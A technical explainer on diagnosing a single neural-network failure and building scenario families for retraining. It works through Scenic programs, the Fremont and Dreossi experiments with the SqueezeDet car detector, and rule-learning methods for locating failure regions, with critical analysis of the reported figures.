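# Turning a single test failure into a family of training scenarios for neural networks

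## Why retraining on a single failure is not enough

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers collect examples, each an input paired with the right answer (its label), and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers agree well with the labels. When testing later turns up an input that the network gets wrong, adding that input to the examples with its correct label and training again seldom removes the fault. The more promising repair is to work out which conditions cause the failure, describe them as a family of situations, and train on many different members of that family.

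*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated test of a controller that had to steer a car around a disabled vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the controller began to change lanes once that distance fell below 15 metres. An automated search over small changes to the scene found an arrangement, with an orange vehicle behind the cones, in which the network missed the cones, the lane change started too late and the car crashed. Retraining on that one image gives the network the right answer for it, but nothing in the image identifies the vehicle's colour as the feature that matters. The network could learn to fit the image by responding to the colour, or to the particular road, camera angle or distance.

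### How far one example can move a network

Training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the label, and the loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the label. The usual method, gradient descent, computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the weights a small step in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times, normally using a small batch of examples for each step.

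Adding one failing image to a training set of 4,000 gives it a 1/4,001 share, or about 0.025%, of the average loss. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows that removing one example from a training set of n shifts the trained weights by roughly 1/n times that example's influence. This influence depends on the gradient of the example's loss and on how much the loss on the other examples would rise if the weights changed. The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have, but Koh and Liang found the approximation still informative for a convolutional network (a common type for images). They also show, in a simpler model, that outliers with high loss have more influence than other examples. A failing image has a high loss, so it affects the weights more than its 0.025% share suggests, at least until the network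 fits it.

What the pull reaches is a separate matter. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) splits the effect of one training step into three factors. After a step of size η on a training example x, the change in the network's log-probabilities for some other input z is approximately

Δ log p(z) ≈ −η · A(z) · K(z, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gap between the network's current answer on x and the label y. K measures how similar the network's gradients are for x and z, and A rescales the result according to what the network already predicts for z. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, one training step on an image of a "4" wrongly raised the probability the network gave to "4" for an image of a "9", but barely changed its predictions for a "0".

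Training on one failing image therefore affects the network's answers only on inputs that it already treats as similar, and may make those answers worse. Once the network answers the image correctly with confidence, G is close to zero, so further training on that image has almost no effect.

An engineer can raise the failure's share of the training set to about 9% by adding 400 slightly altered copies of it to the same 4,000 images. But all 400 show the same car on the same road, so the network can lower its loss on them by relying on any detail they have in common. Fitting details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones is called overfitting. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, replaced a tenth of a training set with cropped, mirrored and blurred versions of one failing image. The percentage of the network's detections that were correct fell from 82.9% to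 78.7%, presumably through overfitting. Near-duplicates are a problem with text too. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, warn that a language model asked to write new examples from a single failed one easily repeats the same entities and the same reasoning in different words.

Training only on a larger set of failures does not solve the problem. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model meant to express chosen internal features of a language model. Training it directly on material for the features it missed fixed 26 of them but broke 304 others.

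### Scenes, families and their notation

A failure case is one concrete input or test run on which the network, or the system that contains it, breaks its requirement. Much of the literature calls it a counterexample. The requirement has to come first, and for a network that finds cars in images it usually rests on two measures. Precision is the share of the network's detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it detects. With TP for correct detections, FP for detections that match no real object and FN for objects missed,

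precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

If the network draws three boxes where there is one car, and one of the boxes is right, precision is 33% and recall is 100%. Both figures depend on the rule for deciding when a box is right. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) accept a box if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover, and they count an image as a failure if its precision or recall is below 75%. For a whole vehicle, the requirement may instead be a minimum distance from the cones.

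A scene is one exact arrangement of objects and conditions from which a simulator makes an image or starts a run. It is defined by quantities such as distance, angle, weather and time of day. The possible values of these quantities form a parameter space *M*, and each scene is a point *m* in it. A generator γ turns that point into an input, x = γ(*m*). Because the generator places every object, it can label the image automatically. Dreossi and colleagues' 2018 generator had 14 such quantities, including the road background, the number and positions of the cars, and the brightness and contrast of the image. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values, so *M* is a far smaller space to search for the cause of a failure.

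The last piece is a probability distribution *P* over *M*, which sets how often each kind of scene appears. A scenario family is a set of related scenes together with such a distribution. The choice of *P* matters because, as Fremont and colleagues point out, drawing twelve cars uniformly from all possible configurations would produce cars that face sideways or intersect one another. Their Scenic language lets an engineer write *M* and *P* together as a short program.

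Fremont and colleagues use four descriptions of a car to show how narrow or broad a family can be. "A car at 1.2 m × 4 m" is a concrete example, with all the probability on a single point. "A car near 1.2 m × 4 m" adds noise, spreading the probability over a small cloud around that point. "A badly-parked car" is a structured scenario. The car may be on any street in any light, so the scenes can lie far apart in *M*, but in each one the car's position relative to the kerb makes it badly parked. "A car on the road" is the generic scenario, which covers everything the network is expected to encounter.

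Retraining on very concrete scenarios has the same problem as retraining on copies of the failure, because the images share incidental details as well as the failing condition. In very generic scenarios, the failing condition may be so rare that it barely affects the average loss. Fremont and colleagues think structured scenarios between these extremes are probably the most useful. One reason is that a family of such scenarios that supplies 10% of the training images has 10% of the weight in the average loss, yet its images all differ and reliably share only the condition that the engineer wants the network to handle.

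### Two kinds of change that do not make a family

Research on neural network failures has given much attention to adversarial examples, which alter an input directly and leave the scene alone. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, describe them as inputs with small, often imperceptible perturbations that force a wrong answer. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that the network misclassifies x + δ. One quick method, the fast gradient sign method, sets

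δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

so that every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Training moves the weights to lower the loss, and this attack moves the pixels to raise it. Retraining on such inputs can make a network harder to attack. It gives an engineer little help with the orange vehicle, since δ corresponds to no colour, distance or weather that anyone could name or go and look for. A change in *M* keeps its meaning: the engineer alters *m*, the generator draws the picture afresh, and the result is another road situation.

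Ordinary augmentation adds cropped, flipped or blurred versions of existing images. These changes are visible and usually leave the label correct, but they cannot put a different vehicle behind the cones or show the cones from the other side. Augmentation is also applied without regard to what the network already gets right. It can still help. When Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues cropped, flipped and blurred half of a varied training set, average precision on their collections of failing images rose by about five percentage points, though new failure cases from the generator raised it by 14 to 16. Fremont and colleagues saw a loss in performance because all their altered images came from one original.

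### The procedure

Put in order, the repair has six steps. The first four follow the debugging method that Fremont and colleagues set out.

1. Reproduce the failure. The engineer finds the point *m* whose scene makes the network fail and confirms that the failure recurs. For a failure seen on a real road, this means rebuilding the scene in a simulator.
2. Vary the scene. Some quantities stay fixed while others change, and the engineer records how often the network fails under each variation. With the cones, one batch would change only the colour of the vehicle behind them, another only the background.
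3. Diagnose. The aim is the root cause, the condition whose presence makes the failure likely and whose removal makes it unlikely. It may be a combination, such as colour together with distance.
4. Define the family, by fixing the root cause and letting everything else range as widely as it does in use.
5. Generate new labelled examples from the family and retrain. The examples can come on top of the old training set (augmentation) or take the place of some of it (replacement), which keeps the size the same and makes the comparison with the old network fairer.
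6. Test for transfer and for regression. Transfer is improvement on cases that played no part in retraining, including neighbouring conditions just outside the family, such as a red vehicle where the family had only orange ones. A regression is behaviour that was right before and is wrong now.

The loop comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, one component proposes a program that works on all the examples so far, and a second searches for an input on which that program violates the specification. Any such input is added to the examples, and the cycle repeats until the search finds none. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues treat retraining on failure cases as an instance of this, with the network as the program being built. The analogy is imperfect because a synthesiser can require the next program to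 handle every counterexample, whereas training only lowers the average loss across examples. Finding no counterexample also proves little unless the search was exhaustive. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) applied the same loop to AI agents that write text-matching patterns. The agents' solutions passed every hidden test, but a targeted search near likely boundaries, such as the empty string, found errors in about a quarter of them.

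The sixth step therefore matters a great deal, as a recent case on real roads shows. In 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, found that its cars would stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the fault was a regression introduced by an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that release, the software sometimes wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus. Waymo identified the cause and updated every affected car by mid-November. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations came after it. Waymo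 says it has had no citations since March 2026. The fix was a software update and may not have involved retraining, but finding the cause and deploying a fix did not establish that the cars now behaved properly around school buses in general.

Checking every possible input is feasible only for very small networks. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained some that can be converted into readable code. One was trained to report how often each symbol in a short sequence occurs. It scored 100% on sampled tests but answered six when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that it counted all seven correctly but had no output label for "seven", because that answer never appeared in its training examples. A second network of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, and all 42 contained a symbol that occurred six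 or seven times. Some of these required no answer higher than six, which the network could output, so the missing label was not the whole cause. Lee and colleagues made high-count sequences the family, drew 45% of the training examples from it and retrained five networks from different random starts. None of the five failed on any input.

Lee and colleagues tried the same remedy on a sorting task, where the known failures included sequences of six identical symbols. Retraining corrected all five of those sequences in every run, but the average number of failures per network, over all 19,530 possible inputs, rose from 11 to 47.8. They suspect that repeated hard examples had pushed distinct ordinary ones out of the training set. When they kept a base of distinct ordinary inputs and mixed the hard cases into it, the average fell to between 11.6 and 15, still no better than before retraining.

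## A worked example: one car detected as three

A network that finds cars in photographs is too large for exhaustive checks like these, so an engineer has to infer the cause of a failure from samples. Fremont and colleagues did this in the experiment that produced the 78.7% figure quoted earlier. They started from one image in which a network detected three cars where there was one, worked out which features of the scene mattered, and retrained the network on two families built from those features.

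The network was SqueezeDet, a convolutional network that detects objects in real time for self-driving cars. The images came from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which served as the simulator. Fremont and colleagues wrote general scenarios with one, two, three and four cars in view, requiring only that each car face within 10 degrees of the road's direction. They generated 1,000 images from each scenario, trained the network on all 4,000 and tested it on 200 more. Precision was 83.1% and recall was 92.6%, so the network missed few cars, but roughly one in six of the boxes it drew was wrong.

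Precision was somewhat higher at noon in sunshine (85.7%) and much lower at midnight in the rain (72.8%). The failing image shows a bright noon, so darkness and bad weather can't explain the failure. The car in the image is a pinkish-grey Dominator, one of the game's car models. It is about 3.5 metres to the right of the camera car and 9.8 metres ahead, facing almost the same way. The network drew three boxes and only one was correct, so its precision was 33.3%.

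### Describing a scene in Scenic

Each run of a Scenic program makes some random choices and outputs one scene. This short program describes a car near the camera in the rain:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model

param weather = 'RAIN'
ego = new Car
other = new Car visible,
    facing Range(-10, 10) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance to other) < 15
```

The first line loads a library for the game, which includes a map of the roads and a definition of a car. `param` sets a property of the whole scene, here the weather. `ego` is the car that carries the camera, and `visible` restricts an object's position to the camera's view.

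The program doesn't specify the camera car's position, colour or model, so Scenic uses the defaults in the library. In the Scenic tutorial's version of the library, a car's default position is a random point on a road, and its default heading is the direction of traffic at that point. For their experiment, Fremont and colleagues drew the model uniformly from 13 models in the game and the colour from statistics on real cars. One default can depend on another, as heading depends on position and width on model, and Scenic determines the order in which to compute them. Defaults are useful for writing a family of scenarios because any property the engineer leaves out still varies as it normally would.

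`Range(-10, 10)` draws a number uniformly between the two limits. Here it turns the second car up to 10 degrees from the direction of the road.

`require` restricts the scenes to those that meet a condition. Scenic draws a scene, checks the condition and, if it fails, discards the scene and draws another. If *x* is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires *x* > 0.5, the remaining values are uniform between 0.5 and 1. Scenic applies some requirements automatically, such as that no two cars overlap. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, `require[0.75]` enforces its condition with a probability of 0.75, which helps when many, but not all, of the scenes in a training set should meet the condition.

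Throwing scenes away is slow when the condition rarely holds, and it never ends when the condition is impossible. Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. Scenic can also rule out parts of the map in advance, such as places too close to the road's edge for a car to fit. This cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more in some cases.

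The last tool is `mutate`. The line `mutate other` adds Gaussian noise to the second car's position and heading. Scenic's *Syntax Guide* gives the default standard deviations as one metre in each horizontal direction and five degrees for the heading, and `mutate other by 2` doubles them. An engineer can use `mutate` to generate many near copies of a single exact scene without rewriting the program.

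The programs printed in the papers need small changes to run today. Since version 3.0, Scenic has required the word `new` before each object, and its visibility checks now account for one object hiding another. The language is still in use, and the documentation for CARLA, a driving simulator, includes a tutorial on it.

The game has no published description of its map, so Fremont and colleagues reconstructed the roads from a bird's-eye picture. The reconstruction was imperfect, and they report in the 2019 version of the paper that some programs put cars on pavements or central reservations. They removed those images by hand.

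### Nine variants of the failing scene

To find out what caused the extra boxes, Fremont and colleagues wrote nine programs that each kept most of the failing scene fixed and let something vary. One of them changed only the background. It kept the car in the same place relative to the camera and moved the whole arrangement to other roads. In current syntax, and leaving out the lines for noon and sunshine, such a program could read:

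```
ego = new Car
new Car offset by (3.5, 9.8),
    facing 7.5 deg relative to ego.heading,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
    with color CarColor.byteToReal([187, 162, 157])
```

They drew 150 images from each program and ran the original network on them. If precision rises a lot when a feature varies, its original value probably helped cause the failure. If precision stays low, the failure occurs with or without that value.

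| Round | What varied | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Car model and colour | 80.3 | 100 |
| First | Background only | 50.5 | 99.3 |
| First | Small noise in position, heading and colour | 62.8 | 100 |
| Second | Position, but staying close to the camera | 53.1 | 99.3 |
| Second | Position anywhere, same apparent angle | 58.9 | 98.6 |
| Second | Position anywhere, any angle | 67.5 | 100 |
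| Second | Background, model and colour | 61.3 | 100 |
| Third | Position, staying close, same apparent angle | 52.4 | 100 |
| Third | Position, staying close, and car model | 58.6 | 100 |

Recall barely changes, so the network almost always found the car, and the differences in precision come from extra boxes. When an image contains one car and the network finds it, precision for that image is 1 / (1 + number of extra boxes). Precision is 100% with no extra boxes, 50% with one and 33.3% with two. An average near 50% therefore means about one extra box per image.

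In the first round, changing the car's model and colour raised precision from 33.3% to 80.3%, not far below the network's usual level. Moving the same car to other roads raised it only to 50.5%. Adding small noise to the car's position, heading and colour gave a precision between these two. Fremont and colleagues concluded that model and colour mattered most, local position and orientation less, and background least.

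The second round looked more closely at position and angle. The angle here is the apparent angle, which Scenic's *Operators Reference* defines as the car's heading relative to the line of sight from the camera. The failing car's heading differs from the camera car's by only 7.5 degrees, but because the car is off to the right, its heading is about 27 degrees from the line of sight, and the camera sees part of its side. Precision was 58.9% when the car could be anywhere but kept this apparent angle, and 67.5% when the angle could change too, which suggested that the angle contributed to the failure. Precision was 61.3% when model and colour varied along with the background, and 50.5% when only the background varied, which Fremont and colleagues took as confirmation that model and colour mattered.

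Precision was just 53.1% when the car was placed in different positions close to the camera, so its closeness may have been what mattered about its position. The third round tested this. With the apparent angle held fixed, precision was 58.9% for cars at any distance and 52.4% for close ones. Varying the model of a close car raised precision from 53.1% to 58.6%, an effect that Fremont and colleagues considered small.

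They concluded that the car model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the error, but that the car model mattered little once the car was close.

### Checking the diagnosis against its own figures

The figures support parts of this better than others. The effect of model and colour at the original location is beyond doubt, but it does not combine with the background in the way that the ranking of features suggests. Four of the results form a small grid:

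| | Original model and colour | Model and colour varied |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 33.3% | 80.3% |
| Background varied | 50.5% | 61.3% |

Varying the car adds 47 points and varying the background adds 17. If the two effects were independent and simply added up, varying both should bring precision to about 97%. The actual figure is 61.3%, which is 19 points *lower* than with the car varied alone. Changing the car nearly cures the failure on the original stretch of road and helps much less elsewhere. The background, which ranked last in the first round, evidently matters in combination with the car. Perhaps the original spot happened to be an easy one for most other cars. (The 33.3% comes from a single image, but the drop from 80.3% to 61.3% does not depend on it.)

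Changing one feature at a time from a single starting scene measures each feature's effect in that scene only. The later rounds varied several features together, but not in every combination. The five features here are model, colour, background, distance and angle, and fixing or freeing each one gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. At 150 images each, the total is 4,800, only a little more than the original training set. A simulator makes this practical, although someone would still have had to remove the images with cars on the pavement.

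Chance also matters more for some comparisons than for others. If the precision of each image lies between one third and one, its standard deviation is at most 33.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two variants of 150 images is at most

√(2 × 33.3² / 150) ≈ 3.8 points.

The 30-point gap between varying the car and varying the background is far larger than that, and so is the 11-point gain from varying model and colour on other roads. The 8.6-point effect of the angle is a little over two standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. The 6.5-point effect of closeness is less than two. This is a worst-case calculation, so the closeness effect may well be real, but 150 images per variant are too few to be sure.

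The conclusion that car model hardly matters is harder to defend. Fremont and colleagues drew it after varying the model of a close car raised precision by 5.5 points. That change is almost as large as the 6.5-point drop from restricting the car to close positions, which they treated as confirming that closeness matters. They also varied model and colour together in the first two rounds, but varied the model in the third without mentioning colour. No variant changed colour alone, so colour might have had a large effect on close cars without anyone noticing.

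There is another reason to suspect that the car itself was part of the problem. When the pinkish-grey Dominator could appear at any distance and any angle, precision was still only 67.5%, compared with 85.7% on ordinary scenes at sunny noon. The comparison is rough because the ordinary scenes contain up to four cars, but a gap of 18 points suggests that this car gave the network trouble even when it wasn't close by.

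The angle, by contrast, may not matter much for close cars. Holding the apparent angle fixed gave 52.4%, and the variant whose description mentions only closeness gave 53.1%. If the angle could change in that second variant, as the description implies, fixing it made no measurable difference.

### Two families and the retraining

Fremont and colleagues built two scenario families from the diagnosis. The first, "close car", restricts the general one-car scenario to scenes in which the car is close to the camera. The second, "close car at a shallow angle", also requires the camera to see the car at a shallow angle. In Scenic, an engineer can express the first by adding a `require` line with an upper limit on the distance, and the second by adding another with a limit on the apparent heading. The choice of limits matters because if "close" extends to 25 metres, the family hardly differs from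 the general scenario. Here people chose both the features and the limits by hand, though automatic methods can do part of this work.

Neither family fixes the car's model or colour, even though varying these had made the largest difference in the first round. Fremont and colleagues say the model seemed not to matter for close cars, but the figures above make that doubtful. Their better reason is that a family limited to one model would have given the network hundreds of pictures of the same car, risking overfitting. Leaving the model free keeps the images varied and still includes some close Dominators.

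For each family, they generated 400 images and replaced 400 of the one-car images in the original training set with them. The new images made up 10% of the training set, which stayed at 4,000 images, and 40% of its one-car images. The third network, included for comparison, was trained with 400 altered copies of the failing image. They then tested every network on general scenes with one to four cars, doubling the test set to 400 images to make small differences easier to detect.

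| Replacement for 10% of the training set | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Altered copies of the failing image | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| Close car | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Close car at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

Retraining on the close-car family raised precision by 4.5 percentage points and lowered recall by 1.1. If the 400 test images contain equal numbers of scenes with one, two, three and four cars, they show 1,000 cars. The original network would then miss about 73 cars and draw about 190 wrong boxes, while the retrained network would miss about 84 and draw about 130 wrong boxes. Whether 60 fewer wrong boxes and 11 more missed cars is an improvement depends on how the vehicle uses the detections, since a wrong box may make it brake unnecessarily and a missed car may lead to a collision.

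Restricting the angle as well reduced the benefit to 1.1 points. Fremont and colleagues suggest that this network may have overfitted to the narrow range of angles. The diagnostic figures fit that explanation. If the angle has little effect on whether a close car causes phantom boxes, restricting it made the images less varied without concentrating them any further on the failure. Each condition an engineer adds to a family needs its own evidence, because an unnecessary one narrows the family without any benefit.

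### Three gaps in the evidence for the repair

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts will not score exactly the same, and the retraining results include no measure of this variation. A separate experiment on overlapping cars gives some idea of its size. Fremont and colleagues trained each version in that experiment eight times, and the spread in precision on ordinary test images was between 0.7 and 3.7 points, depending on the training data and the test. If each figure in the close-car experiment comes from a single training run, the difference between two of them would vary by about 1.4 times as much, or roughly 1 to 5 points. A gain of 4.5 points is convincing if the variation is near 1 point but unremarkable if it is near 5, and the same is true of the 4.2-point loss from altered copies. The 1.1-point gain from the narrower family and the changes in recall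 are too small to interpret.

The diagnosis has a similar problem, because all nine variants were run on one trained network. Another network trained on the same 4,000 images might have drawn a single box around the Dominator and made its mistakes elsewhere. Running the variants on several networks would have distinguished weaknesses that come from the training data, which new data can repair, from accidents of one training run.

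The baseline is also easy to beat. All 400 of its images derive from one picture, so the comparison mainly shows that varied new scenes work better than near-duplicates. It cannot show that *close* cars were the right scenes to add. Better comparisons were available at little cost:

- 400 images from the `mutate` program, which Fremont and colleagues had already written for the first round. These would have shown whether small random changes to the failing scene are enough.
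- 400 images of Dominators at any distance, to test the feature that the diagnosis had set aside.
- 400 images of distant cars, chosen because the diagnosis gives no reason to expect them to help.

If distant cars had raised precision as much as close ones, the diagnosis would have contributed little to the repair.

The most important omission is a test on close cars. Fremont and colleagues report that retraining greatly reduced false detections like the original one, but their figures are for general scenes, most of which contain several cars at various distances, so they don't show which kinds of scenes improved. Large, clear views of cars may be good training material in general. If so, the network could have improved on all sorts of scenes while still detecting nonexistent cars beside a nearby Dominator.

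Running the retrained network on the existing 1,350 images from the nine variants would have shown whether precision had risen towards the network's normal level on the variants where it had been 50% to 53%. Testing it on new close-car images, kept out of training, would have measured the effect on the whole family. If the diagnosis is right, precision should rise a lot on close cars and only a little on distant ones. An equal rise on both would mean that the new images helped for some other reason.

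## Finding the limits of the family automatically

Fremont and colleagues chose the features and limits of their close-car family by hand, but several methods make one or both of these choices automatically. These methods look for a region *R* of the parameter space *M* in which the network fails unusually often, and two quantities show how good a candidate region is:

failure rate(*R*) = P(failure | *m* in *R*)

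coverage(*R*) = P(*m* in *R* | failure)

The failure rate is the share of the region's scenes on which the network fails. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the region. (For a rule that predicts failure, these are the rule's precision and recall.) The two are linked:

coverage(*R*) = failure rate(*R*) × share(*R*) / overall failure rate

Here share(*R*) is the probability that a randomly drawn scene falls in the region.

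Suppose a detector fails on 500 of 10,000 random scenes, mostly when a car is close. An engineer who widens the distance limit might see these invented figures:

| Nearest car within | Scenes | Failures | Failure rate | Coverage | Failure rate in the newly added strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 200 | 120 | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| 10 m | 800 | 320 | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| 15 m | 2,000 | 420 | 21% | 84% | 8.3% |
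| 25 m | 5,000 | 470 | 9.4% | 94% | 1.7% |
| Any distance | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 100% | 0.6% |

A limit of 5 metres leaves three quarters of the failures outside the family. A limit of 25 metres includes nearly all of them, but the network already handles nine in ten of the family's scenes. The last column shows that moving the limit from 10 to 15 metres adds scenes that fail somewhat more often than average (8.3% against 5%), while moving it to 25 metres adds scenes that fail less often. A sensible limit is probably between 10 and 15 metres.

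The engineer can read this off a table when there is only one feature. Fourteen features, some of them categories such as car model, create far too many possible regions to tabulate, so the engineer needs a method that searches for good ones.

### Error tables

The simplest approach is to record what the failing images have in common. Dreossi and colleagues kept an "error table" with one row for each failing image and one column for each feature. Some columns hold values that their image generator used, such as brightness and the position of each car. Others hold descriptions that a person supplies, such as a car's colour or whether the road runs through a forest. Analysing the table narrows the region of *M* from which the sampler chooses the next points to generate.

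For features with a natural order, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the rows of a table spread out most. If each row is a vector mᵢ, with the average row subtracted, the first principal component is the vector *v* of length 1 that maximises

Σ (v · mᵢ)²

Each entry of *v* belongs to one feature, and a large entry means that the failures vary a lot in that feature. For 500 failing images, the largest entries were 0.74 for the sideways position of the first car, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast.

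Dreossi and colleagues interpret such entries in two opposite ways. When they describe the method, they call a feature with a large entry a "don't care", because the network fails whatever the feature's value, and treat a small entry as a sign that changing the feature affects the outcome. For the 500 images, however, they conclude that the network is not robust to changes in the three features with large entries, and they recommend varying those features most. In a later analysis, position had an entry of 0.77, and brightness, contrast and sharpness had entries between 0.28 and 0.44. They conclude that the network is more sensitive to alterations of the image than to the position of objects, which fits the first interpretation.

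Neither interpretation can be right in general, because the table contains no passing images. Suppose the sampler draws position uniformly between 0 and 1. If position has no effect, the failures are spread evenly and the variance of their positions is 0.083. If the network fails only at positions below 0.1, the variance is 0.0008. If it fails only near the two edges, below 0.1 or above 0.9, the variance is 0.203. Position fully determines the outcome in both of the last two cases, but the variance is far below the no-effect value in one and well above it in the other.

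The engineer wants to know how the chance of failure depends on a feature *x*, and by Bayes' rule

P(failure | x) = P(x | failure) × P(failure) / P(x)

A table of failures provides only the first factor on the right. The other factors require no new images, since the generator has already made the passing ones. In one run of 10,000 random tries, 103 images failed, which left 9,897 passing images for comparison.

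Features without an order, such as car model, have no direction to analyse, so Dreossi and colleagues counted which combinations of values occurred most often among the failures. They suggest limiting the size of the combinations because the number of possibilities grows quickly. Their 35 road backgrounds and 36 car models give 1,260 pairings of one road with one car, but about 1.6 million ways to choose a road and three cars. Of the 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They take this to mean that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. However, the 13 cases cover only 2.6% of the failures, and the failure rate for such scenes is unknown, so the network may have handled hundreds of others correctly.

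The analysis made failures easier to find. When Dreossi and colleagues restricted the sampler to the regions the analysis had identified, 10,000 tries produced 329 failures, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling. The failure rate was still only 3.3%. Car models common in the failures included a white Porsche and a yellow Corvette, and the common backgrounds were detailed, such as an indoor car park.

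However, a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly through the space and uses no information about failures, found 287. This is puzzling, because the failing part of *M* occupies the same share of the space in both cases, so evenly spread points should land in it about as often as random points do. The paper also reports that the Halton sequence took 92 seconds on average to find a failure and random sampling took 30, which seems inconsistent with the Halton sequence finding more failures. If 287 is the right figure for unguided search, guidance added about 15%, and something else caused the tripling over random sampling.

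The retraining result is similarly uncertain. Dreossi and colleagues added 250 failures from the guided search to the training set and tested the network on a mix of failure cases. Precision was 76.6% and recall 88.1%, almost the same as with 750 randomly found failures (77.0% and 88.2%). They credit the error table with matching that result using a third of the images. But in another of their experiments, training with 255 randomly found failures gave 82.0% precision on unseen failures, and training with 750 gave 80.0%. About 250 failures may therefore be enough, whether the search is guided or random.

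### Rules learned from passing and failing scenes

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) kept the passing images. They started with a Scenic program and a trained detector, then added conditions to the program that make the detector more likely to fail.

They drew 950 scenes from the program, rendered them in Grand Theft Auto V and ran SqueezeDet on them, this time trained on 10,000 images. They labelled an image "correct" if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.8:

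F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Kim and colleagues paired each label with a row of features: the weather, the time of day, and each car's model, colour, heading and position. They also computed features that the game doesn't provide, such as the distance from the camera. They then used two standard algorithms to find conditions that separate the two labels.

A decision tree splits the rows at the feature and threshold that best separate correct from incorrect, then splits each part again. The conditions along one path through the tree form a rule. The anchors algorithm starts from a single scene and looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the outcome the same while everything else varies. It needs so many trials that running the simulator each time would be very slow, so Kim and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to stand in for both the simulator and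 the detector. They also tried refining the labels with patterns of activity inside the network, which helped with rules for correct detections but generally not with rules for failures.

To test the failure rules, they added each to its program, generated 500 new images and measured the failure rate again. The table shows the best rule for each of four scenarios.

| Scenario | Conditions in the rule | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Coverage |
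|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car intrudes over a traffic island | Within 8.84 m, *x* coordinate at most −200.76, model "Pranger" | 34.7% | 87.2% | At most about 18% |
| One car hides another at a junction | After 7:30, any weather except "neutral", first car within 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% | Could be high |
| Three cars merge in front of a low sun | Before 8:00, "neutral" weather, limits on one car's heading and another's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% | At most about 1% |
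| One car cuts in while another crosses the centre line | Three particular car models, two of them in limited colours | 10.4% | 57.3% | About 0.003% |

The paper does not give the coverage figures in the last column, but they follow from the formula above if the programs draw car models, colours, weather and times uniformly, as Kim and colleagues describe. The fourth rule requires each of three cars to be one particular model out of 14, and its colour limits admit about 1.5% of the remaining scenes. About one random scene in 180,000 meets all these conditions. Even at a failure rate of 57.3%, such scenes account for only about 3 in 100,000 of the scenario's failures.

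Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rules had very low recall on the test data, in some cases zero. They also report a "feature space coverage" of 69% to 96% for the best rules, but this figure can't be the share of scenes that meet a rule's conditions. If the fourth rule applied to 87% of scenes and 57% of those failed, the whole scenario would fail at least about half the time, but it fails 10.4% of the time.

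The narrowness arises because Kim and colleagues picked the rule with the highest precision and considered how many scenes it covered only to break ties. For retraining, it would make more sense to set a minimum coverage and then pick the rule with the highest failure rate among those that meet it. A training set drawn from the fourth family would repeat the same three car models, two of them in similar colours, which risks overfitting. They did not retrain the detector on any of these families, so the effect is unknown.

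The second rule may be the most useful. Its conditions on time and weather exclude few scenes, and both also appear in the rule for *correct* detections in the same scenario, so they can't explain the difference between success and failure. The remaining condition is that the first car is less than 11.3 metres away.

This agrees with the manual diagnosis of the Dominator image and gives a number for the distance limit. The first rule also sets a distance limit but combines it with a particular car model, which is some evidence against Fremont and colleagues' conclusion that the car model hardly matters once a car is close.

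The labels are also flawed because a single error lowers F1 less when an image contains more cars. One extra box in an image with one car brings F1 down to 0.67, which counts as a failure, but a detector can miss one of four cars and still score 0.86, which counts as correct. The fourth scenario contains four cars, two of them dangerous, so the detector could miss a dangerous one and pass.

The rules are also limited to the features in the table. The game sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera, and the detector often mistook them for cars, but the table had no column for them. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why the anchors algorithm did poorly in the second scenario. The camera's position was also fixed within each scenario, so the condition on the *x* coordinate is meaningless on any other road.

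### From real photographs to simulator settings

Error tables and rule learning both need the simulator settings behind every failing image, which real photographs don't have. One solution is to group the failing photographs by what happens inside the network, then look for simulator settings that produce the same kind of failure.

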